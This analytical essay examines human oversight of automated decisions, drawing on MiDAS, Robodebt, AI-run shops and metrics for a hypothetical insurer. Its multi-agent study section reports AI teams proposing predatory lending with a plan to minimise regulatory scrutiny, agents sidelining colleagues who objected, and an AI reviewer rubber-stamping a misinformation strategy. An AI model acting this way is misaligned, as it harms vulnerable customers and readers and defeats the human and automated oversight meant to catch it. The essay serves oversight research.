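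The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator took part, which suggests that people stopped some false accusations, although the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest. Even with an investigator involved, 44 percent of findings were wrong. Staff who made fraud determinations used the same logic trees as the software, so many of them may have been applying a bad rule by hand. Requiring a signature on every case would not have changed that rule.

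The agency's log marked each automatic step "batch". The agency's witness reviewed the file of one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, and attributed the fraud findings to an examiner. But the log marked those steps "batch" and showed them happening within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An assessor who relied on the agency's own account would have counted them as human decisions.

It's unclear how much the agency's capacity grew, because its review gives no earlier caseload for comparison. If an examiner needed an hour per case and worked 1,600 hours a year, the 40,195 cases decided by computer would have taken about 25 years of work, or 14 examiners over the 22 months. Some of that work may have moved to the appeals stage. FOX 17 (2016) reports a state audit in which the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

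### Who objected in Michigan, and what stopped the system

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had directed the agency until 2011 and later led its policy group, testified that he recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud and that his advice wasn't followed. He was a defendant when he testified, so he had a reason to distance himself from the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the record doesn't establish which director he told.

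If his account is right, his advice changed nothing because only the director could approve changes to the system. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates every week or two but said she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS.

She ordered the agency to switch off automated fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor formally found that November that the practice violated federal rules, which the agency disputed in a letter Geskey drafted. The people in charge could stop the system with a single order, but they took 22 months to do so, and in that time the system made an average of about 2,000 wrong findings a month against claimants.

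Other institutions then made it harder to return to the old practices. A federal court agreement codified the new ones, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. The agency also began refunding more than $20.8 million.

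Far fewer people received compensation beyond refunds. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants. A 2019 ruling had reduced the number who were eligible (State of Michigan, 2022), so the size of the settlement is a poor guide to how many people the system harmed. A federal appeals court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity from the remaining claims against them without deciding whether the agency's forms had been unconstitutional (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

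### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. Welfare recipients had to report their income every two weeks. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the figures didn't match, it automatically raised a debt against them.

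This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars every two weeks for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She earns 26,000 dollars that year, an average of 1,000 dollars every two weeks. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation implies that she hid 1,000 dollars in each two-week period.

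A payslip would have corrected the mistake, but the scheme no longer required officials to find one. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. Recipients had to supply that evidence themselves. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department had flags to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but it applied the flags inconsistently and they often lapsed.

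Automation let the department pursue far more cases. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 income mismatches a year by hand, while the automated scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week at its busiest. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about 4,300 dollars each. ACS puts the number of people at 526,000, perhaps because it counts everyone who received a debt notice.

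Senior people chose this design too. Officials at the Department of Human Services devised its essential features and put them to two ministers in February 2015, according to a passage of the commission's report quoted on the blog North Coast Voices. Government lawyers had warned months earlier that averaging didn't comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed. The commission recommended that such proposals include the underlying legal advice, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

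Objections from outside the department also failed for years. The scheme survived several inquiries by oversight bodies and many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging, partly because a tribunal can cancel one person's debt while leaving the rule in place for everyone who didn't appeal. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, the same month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission's report, which calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

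### Lost control or badly used control

An institution can hand its decisions to a machine without using advanced AI. Robodebt and MiDAS both ran on simple rules. Robodebt's central calculation was a single division, and a clerk could have followed MiDAS's logic trees by hand.

One could object that nobody lost control. Senior officials chose the rules, the software applied them as written, and the officials could end each system when they decided to. On this view, powerful people in Michigan and Australia used software to do harm, and automation mattered mainly because it let them harm more people.

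I think this is right about control over rules but incomplete about individual cases. No person decided most of the Michigan accusations, and the examiners who might have noticed that a claimant had made an honest mistake never saw those files. When fewer people come across such mistakes, a director who says she knows of no issues may really not know of any.

Officials at both agencies could intervene throughout, but did so only after a long delay. An assessor should therefore ask how long evidence of a mistake takes to reach someone who can change the rule, and what that person did the last time they received it.

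The distinction also affects the remedy. If people have lost the ability to intervene, the institution needs to rebuild it, for example by hiring examiners or keeping a manual process ready. If they can intervene but don't, hiring more examiners may do little good, and independent legal review or a court with power over the rule itself is more likely to help.

More advanced software could make the first problem worse. Anyone who read Michigan's logic trees could see that they treated silence as proof of intent. A learned model might treat silence the same way without any line of code that shows it, so officials would have to discover the flaw before they could fix it.

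### Human review in a current Medicare program

A more recent American program requires a person to make the kind of decision that Michigan automated. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, announced a trial called WISeR, planned for six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Private companies use AI and other technology to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. Under the announced design, only a licensed clinician can make the final decision that a request doesn't meet Medicare's requirements.

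If the companies follow this design, a person signs every refusal. That is an improvement on MiDAS, but doctors also signed the refusals made by Cigna's PxDx system. CMS also planned to pay the companies a share of the money that their reviews save, so their clinicians may be under pressure to agree when the software recommends refusal. CMS could test whether clinicians defer to the software by planting valid requests with a recommendation to refuse and counting how many they approve.

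### Shops run by AI agents

Some companies have handed AI agents a whole business instead of one type of decision. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how agents behave in such roles, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in spring 2026. An agent named Luna runs it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the shop "Anthropic-backed" and reports that Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

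Andon Labs decided to open a shop, chose San Francisco and signed a three-year lease before handing the rest to Luna, an AI agent, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna then posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, and the people it hired greet customers and restock the shelves. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, therefore overstates Luna's role in writing that it has "complete control" while the founders are free to watch. Luna makes most of the business decisions, but people made the largest commitment before it took over and still do the physical work.

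The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal, and several of the results are unflattering. Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to order stock, set prices and make a profit. People quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). When the people who run an institution stop making its decisions, control may therefore pass to its customers as well as its software.

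Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent named Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that the agent ordered 120 eggs in its first week of buying stock, although the café has no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

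The baristas recognized these mistakes because they knew the kitchen firsthand. But they found out after the agent had placed the orders, so they could only limit the consequences. Catching a mistake late is harmless when the order is for eggs, but would be much more harmful with insurance claims. Where the agent also hires the staff, as in San Francisco, an assessor should check whether an employee who often objects risks losing shifts or her job, and whether she can complain to a person.

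Funny purchases also make better stories than sensible ones, so to judge how well an agent runs a shop, an assessor would need the shop's accounts, the total number of orders, and the number that people stopped or reversed.

### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, announced a more ambitious experiment in July 2026. It planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of the company, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. The founders say they first tested the AI on the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Hemmadi (2026), in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, reports that the purchase is meant to demonstrate Skyfall's technology.

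According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, Skyfall says its systems simulate thousands of possible decisions and predict their effects on a business. Its chief executive told BetaKit, in *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), that the opportunity "is in the trillions" because the company wants to automate every part of every business. These are a seller's claims about its own product, and the July reports describe only a plan, with no purchase or results.

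Companies have announced AI executives before. In 2022, according to PYMNTS, the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft named a virtual executive as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, and the spirits company Dictador appointed a robot as an experimental chief executive. As with AI board members, the title doesn't show which decisions the software makes, which is a reason to wait for evidence.

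"Much of the company" also leaves unclear which powers people would keep. Skyfall would own the business, so it could presumably replace the AI, sell the business or close it. An assessor would want to know who can move money out of the bank account, sign a contract or dismiss an employee, and whether the AI needs permission for any of these. Without those details, the plan could describe anything from an automated company to an ordinary one whose managers take a lot of advice from software.

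Success might not show much about larger institutions either. UNLEASH (2026) argues that such a small business is manageable because it contains little organization, with no middle managers to misinterpret a decision and no teams that quietly ignore a policy. But the same reasoning suggests that a small firm could lose human control more easily than a large one, since it has fewer people who could refuse an order.

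### How teams of AI agents behave

An institution that automates heavily will probably use many agents with different jobs, and a team may decide differently from any one of its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team built on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its Claude Opus 4.1 model.

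Ten of the 12 tasks simulated a consulting firm that had to write a proposal for a client. Each was based on conduct that a different US federal agency had penalized, such as discriminatory lending. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. The researchers told the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so that roles alone couldn't explain any difference between it and the team.

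The other two tasks each simulated a software team in which a project manager assigned work to coders. One team built a news recommendation system using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed all 12 tasks so that the business goal conflicted with behaving well.

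An AI grader scored the proposals on business value and on what the study calls ethics, meaning how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the two software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code and measured views and false articles in one, and costs and missed sepsis cases in the other. All scores run from 0 to 1.

In one task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this to be predatory lending, and instead proposed a program to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers, along with a compliance plan to minimize regulatory scrutiny. In their summary, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics,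 while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

The table gives the average difference between a team and a single agent. A positive number means that the team scored higher.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused tasks more often than teams, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but more than three-quarters of the ethics gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals from the consulting tasks. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. These raters gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38, so the gap didn't come only from the AI grader, although the raters agreed with the grader only moderately (a correlation of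 0.57).

The gap seems to have had two causes. First, when a manager agent split up a task, each of the other agents considered only its own part, and concerns the manager left out of the instructions tended to disappear. Second, some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped including the objectors. If Geskey's testimony is accurate, much the same happened to him.

Review by other agents often didn't help. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict between the two. This looks a lot like ratification rather than review, and it is a reason not to count an automated reviewer as a safeguard until someone has tested whether it catches planted flaws.

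The gap varies greatly by model. It nearly disappeared in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5, a later version that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. In the news task, single agents and teams improved equally with the newer model, so the gap stayed the same. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and as a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working as a team. By contrast, varying the consulting firm's structure across 90 versions made little difference.

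These were also simulations, in which nobody carried out the proposals and no person worked in the teams. In a real consulting firm, a partner and the client would read the loan proposal and might reject it, though the compliance plan could reassure a reader who didn't look closely at who would get the loans. The study also didn't compare the AI teams with teams of people, so the results can't show that an AI team would behave worse than the staff it replaced. Human organizations committed the offenses on which the ten consulting tasks were based.

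Testing each agent separately isn't enough. An institution that uses a team of agents should also give the whole team a task with a profitable but unlawful solution, then check whether the proposal that reaches a person mentions the problem, including any objection an agent raised.

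## Combining the measures and acting on them

The table combines the hypothetical insurer's results for both years. The signed share comes from the audited log, the catch rate from planted flaws, and reach from dividing the number of claims by the number of human decision-makers.

| Hypothetical insurer | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Human decision-makers | 500 | 100 |
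| Reach per human decision-maker | 2,000 claims | 30,000 claims |
| Signed share | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| Catch rate | 70 percent | 15 percent |
| Tested human share | 70 percent | 3 percent |
| Rule changes that the board amended | No figure | 0 of 12 |
| Claims in which a person would have stopped an error of the tested kind | 700,000 | 90,000 |
| The same, per human decision-maker | 1,400 | 900 |

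The 700,000 and 90,000 are the tested human share multiplied by the number of claims (0.70 × 1,000,000 in Year 1 and 0.03 × 3,000,000 in Year 3). They represent claims in which a person would have stopped an error if the proposal had contained one, not errors actually caught. If 3 percent of proposals contained an error in each year, reviewers would have stopped 21,000 errors in Year 1 and 2,700 in Year 3.

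Each person signs three times as many claims as before, but the share of flaws they catch is less than a quarter of what it was. Effective checking per person therefore fell by about a third, while reach per person rose fifteenfold. Given the interval for the catch rate, effective checking in Year 3 was between roughly 650 and 1,250 claims per person, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 1,400 in Year 1. The gap between the two measures, which counts the claims in which nobody would have stopped the error, grew much faster than reach, from 600 per decision-maker in Year 1 to 29,100 in Year 3.

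If claims are weighted by money and the catch rate is the same for large and small claims, the tested human share in Year 3 is 9 percent instead of 3. The payments that people effectively check still fell from $1.4 billion to $540 million, but they rose from $2.8 million to $5.4 million per decision-maker. Someone worried about the hypothetical insurer's solvency could fairly say that each remaining reviewer protects more than before, while someone worried about claimants could say that each protects less.

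The board's record belongs in the table but not in the calculation, because even a fairly active board might leave 12 drafts unamended. The scope of the software's authority is also worth adding as a row, and Boudreaux suggested tracking it in his RAND interview. At the hypothetical insurer, AI both settles claims and drafts the rules for settling them, which no row currently shows.

### Why a single index is risky

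A regulator who oversees 200 institutions will want one number for each. Suppose she averages the signed share and the catch rate. The table compares the hypothetical insurer's Year 3 arrangements with the two alternatives for the same 100 people, using the catch rates assumed earlier.

| Arrangement | Signed share | Catch rate | Average of the two | Tested human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 as it is | 20 percent | 15 percent | 17.5 | 3 percent |
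| A person signs every claim, in 3.2 minutes | 100 percent | 2 percent | 51 | 2 percent |
| People sign 200,000 claims, in 48 minutes each | 6.7 percent | 70 percent | 38 | 4.7 percent |

The average nearly triples if the hypothetical insurer makes its staff approve everything, although they would then stop fewer errors than before. These token approvals also score higher than deeper reviews, in which people stop the most errors. The ranking depends entirely on the weights, and the data provide no basis for choosing them. Approving everything ranks first if the signed share counts for more than about 42 percent of the index, and deeper reviews rank first if it counts for less.

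Once the index becomes a target, managers also have a reason to focus on whichever part is easiest to raise. They can add signatures with one change to a form, but raising the catch rate takes time, training and better information.

The tested human share removes this loophole by multiplying the two figures. But a share of 3 percent could mean that people sign everything and catch almost nothing, or that they sign very little and check it very well, and those institutions need different remedies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a score from 0 to 1 as shorthand for human agency, and acknowledges that such a score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

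It's safer to publish the parts and look at how they move together.

| Signed share | Catch rate | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The institution automated some cases and still reviews the rest properly | Whether serious cases still reach a person |
| Holds | Falls | Approval is turning into ratification | How long reviewers have, and who writes what they read |
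| Rises | Falls | Managers may be chasing the signed share | Whether anyone's bonus depends on it |
| Falls | Falls | Fewer decisions get a human check, and the checks are worse | Whether people could take the work back |

The hypothetical insurer matches the last row. These explanations are only starting points, because a catch rate can also fall when the assessor plants harder flaws.

### When the more automated institution grows faster

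A regulator can test every institution each year, find no change in any of them, and still miss a large loss of human control across the industry. Suppose two firms have human control of 0.7 and 0.1, and the first holds 90 percent of their combined outward power. Average control, weighted by outward power, is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.64. If the shares move to 40 and 60 percent, the average falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.34, although neither firm changed how it makes decisions.

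The simple average of the two firms stays at 0.4, and a count of what individuals hold outside the firms wouldn't show the change either. To see it, the regulator has to record how much outward power each institution has. The total therefore has to include institutions as units, even if nobody regards their power as human.

If s is a firm's share of outward power and h its human control, the change in the average has two parts:

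ΔC = Σ(Δs × h) + Σ(s × Δh)

The first sum uses the starting value of h and measures the effect of growth. The second uses the final value of s and measures the effect of changes inside firms. Here the first sum is −0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.30, and the second is zero.

Whether people steer less than before depends on how the second firm grew. If it took business from the first and their combined power stayed at 100 units, people steer 34 units instead of 64. But if the first firm kept its 90 units and the second grew from 10 to 135, people steer 76.5 units, more than at the start, because automation added decisions without displacing the ones people controlled. An industry report should therefore give the total as well as the average.

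The shift could be gradual. If the second firm grew 30 percent faster than the first each year, the shares would take about ten years to move this far. Every annual report during that time could truthfully state that human control was stable at both firms.

A rule against lowering human control wouldn't help, because neither firm would break it. A regulator could instead require more human control in a firm as its market share grows. But if the automated firm is growing because it pays fair claims faster, this rule would penalize it for treating customers well. The regulator would need to know how good the firm's decisions are before imposing the rule.

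### What the responses cost

The table estimates what four responses would cost the hypothetical insurer each year, at 60 dollars per staff hour.

| Response | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A person must sign every claim where denial would do severe harm | 150,000 hours, or 9 million dollars | Signers may approve anything |
| Reviewers read original documents for ten extra minutes per signed claim | 100,000 hours, or 6 million dollars | Reviewers may not use them |
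| People sign 200,000 claims instead of 600,000, with more time for each | No extra hours, but 400,000 more unsigned claims | More time may not restore the catch rate |
| Staff judge 400 old claims without AI, twice a year | 640 hours, or about 38,000 dollars | The drill may reveal lost skill without restoring it |

The first response is a version of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation to set minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They think the level should depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the makeup of decisive coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

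The hypothetical insurer could meet this requirement without hiring. Spending half an hour on each of the 300,000 severe-harm claims would take 150,000 of its staff's 160,000 hours. The remaining 10,000 hours would cover 20,000 other claims, so the signed share would fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent. But if the extra time raised the catch rate even to 50 percent, reviewers would stop half the flaws in the severe-harm claims instead of 1.5 percent. A regulator who watched only the signed share would see this as a loss of human control.

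A minimum that only requires someone to be present could produce 300,000 token approvals. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece published by the World Economic Forum, instead proposes requiring people to demonstrate that they can override the system. For the hypothetical insurer, that could mean requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of the flaws that an outside body plants in the severe-harm claims.

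Independent information matters most when the software is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI in medical diagnosis and found that people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Incorrect suggestions also misled physicians who had been trained in the limits of AI, so training is a poor substitute for evidence from outside the system.

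Access to that evidence may not be enough either. *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of around 55 percent even when the information needed to catch the mistake was available to them. Before spending $6 million, the hypothetical insurer should give the original documents to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two groups' catch rates. Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the recommendation might make them use the documents more.

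### Whether people could take the work back

An institution may accept that software makes most of its decisions on the assumption that people could always take over again. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing this assumption by assessing whether the organization could restore human decision-making. They add that restoring it would require preserving expertise and institutional knowledge.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees that discovered by accident that its accountants had lost skills while software did the work. For at least seven years, the software had automated the firm's accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery that loses value over time. After the firm dropped it to simplify its computer systems, three experienced accountants told the researchers that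 they struggled with work they had once known how to do. The firm had to rebuild the skill laboriously, on the job.

Nobody had planned for this, because nothing looked wrong while the software ran. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills are eroding. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), notes that accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, so the firm's accountants carried the risk for work they no longer fully understood. The case rests on what a few people at one firm remembered, and the 2018 paper cites research in which automation either didn't reduce skills or replaced old ones with new ones.

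Experiments show that a short period of AI help can lower unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. On the last three problems, those who had started with the assistant solved 57 percent, and the others solved 74 percent.

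Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, since people in the AI group could pass the early problems by copying answers. The second trial tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed to begin with. The participants were online volunteers who worked for about 15 minutes and faced no penalty for wrong answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this and similar experiments don't establish lasting loss of skill.

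Evidence from professionals is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

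A Norwegian trial then followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The change was not significant for them or for inexperienced doctors. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

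Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. Budzyń's team measured the doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other patients, so the drop may disappear once they stop using AI altogether. If so, an institution would be weakest in the first weeks after an AI shutdown, when it most needs its people to perform.

The accountants may have recovered more slowly because software had taken over their whole task, whereas the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. At the hypothetical insurer, the adjusters who sign claims are more like the doctors, but for the kinds of claims that no longer reach anyone, the insurer is more like the accounting firm.

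Results from normal work with the software can't show how much skill staff retain. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked for help. The AI users' earlier results overstated how well they would do alone. A drill to measure remaining skill therefore has to be done without the software.

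The hypothetical insurer could start with copies of closed claims, so that the test doesn't delay any payments. Staff would judge 400 of them without recommendations or summaries, and a panel of experienced adjusters would mark the answers. A sample of 400 is enough to measure accuracy to within about four or five percentage points. The assessor should include kinds of claims that people stopped handling in Year 2, because staff are most likely to have lost skill at those.

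A drill should test capacity too. With 250 working days a year, 12,000 claims arrive each day. At the old pace of 48 minutes per claim, 100 people can decide 800 of them, so one day without software would leave 11,200 people waiting. If staff spent 30 minutes on each claim, they could decide 1,280, just above the 1,200 severe-harm claims that arrive daily. A realistic fallback plan would send those claims to people first and either delay the rest or pay small ones by a simple fixed rule. The drill would show whether staff can find the severe-harm claims without the software that normally sorts them.

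Managers could also plant a faulty rule in a test copy of the system and time how long a report of it takes to reach someone with the power to suspend it. In Michigan, the agency issued automated fraud findings for 22 months before its director stopped them.

### When less human control is acceptable

Claimants may care much more about being paid fairly and promptly than about who approved the payment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) presents the more general idea that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

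Medicine has some of the best evidence that less human involvement can be better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, a sign of missed cases, were no more common. In another trial, software screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease with no specialist checking its results, and it met the accuracy targets set in advance.

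A person working with a model can do worse than the model alone. In a trial with written cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. This is only one trial, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor has to find out from a patient.

These studies checked results against evidence that didn't come from the software, such as cancers that appeared later. An insurer has no equivalent unless it creates one, for example by having independent adjusters decide a random sample of unsigned claims. An average error rate can also hide a very bad year. Suppose software decides 1 percent of claims wrongly in nine years out of ten and 20 percent in the tenth, after a bad update. Its average is 2.9 percent, slightly better than a human process that is wrong on 3 percent every year. But in the bad year the hypothetical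 insurer would make 600,000 wrong decisions, and its reviewers would catch almost none of them. Part of the value of human checks is protection against such a year, which a comparison from a good year doesn't measure.

Better software may also make the insurance harder to keep. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people put less effort into learning as AI gets more accurate, which erodes the knowledge they share. In the model, people are better off overall with moderately accurate AI but can be worse off when it is very accurate. The result is theoretical and concerns whole communities, but it is a reason to keep running drills when the software performs well.

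The other condition is that people can contest what the software decides. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that decisions made with AI are democratically legitimate only if they stay under identifiable human authority and are transparent enough to challenge. A formal right of appeal alone doesn't meet that standard. Nobody had appealed any of the roughly 44,000 wrong fraud findings that Michigan later reversed. An institution that relies on appeals should also review a random sample of the denials that people didn't appeal. Reviewing 1,000 denials a year at half an hour each would take the hypothetical insurer 500 hours.

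By these standards, a claim needs human approval less when the claimant would notice a mistake and the insurer could still correct it, as with most windshield claims. Suppose ten of the 100 decision-makers work on windshield claims, and a year of independent checks shows that the software handles them well. Moving those ten people to severe-harm claims would free 16,000 hours, enough to judge 32,000 more severe-harm claims properly. People currently sign only 30,000.
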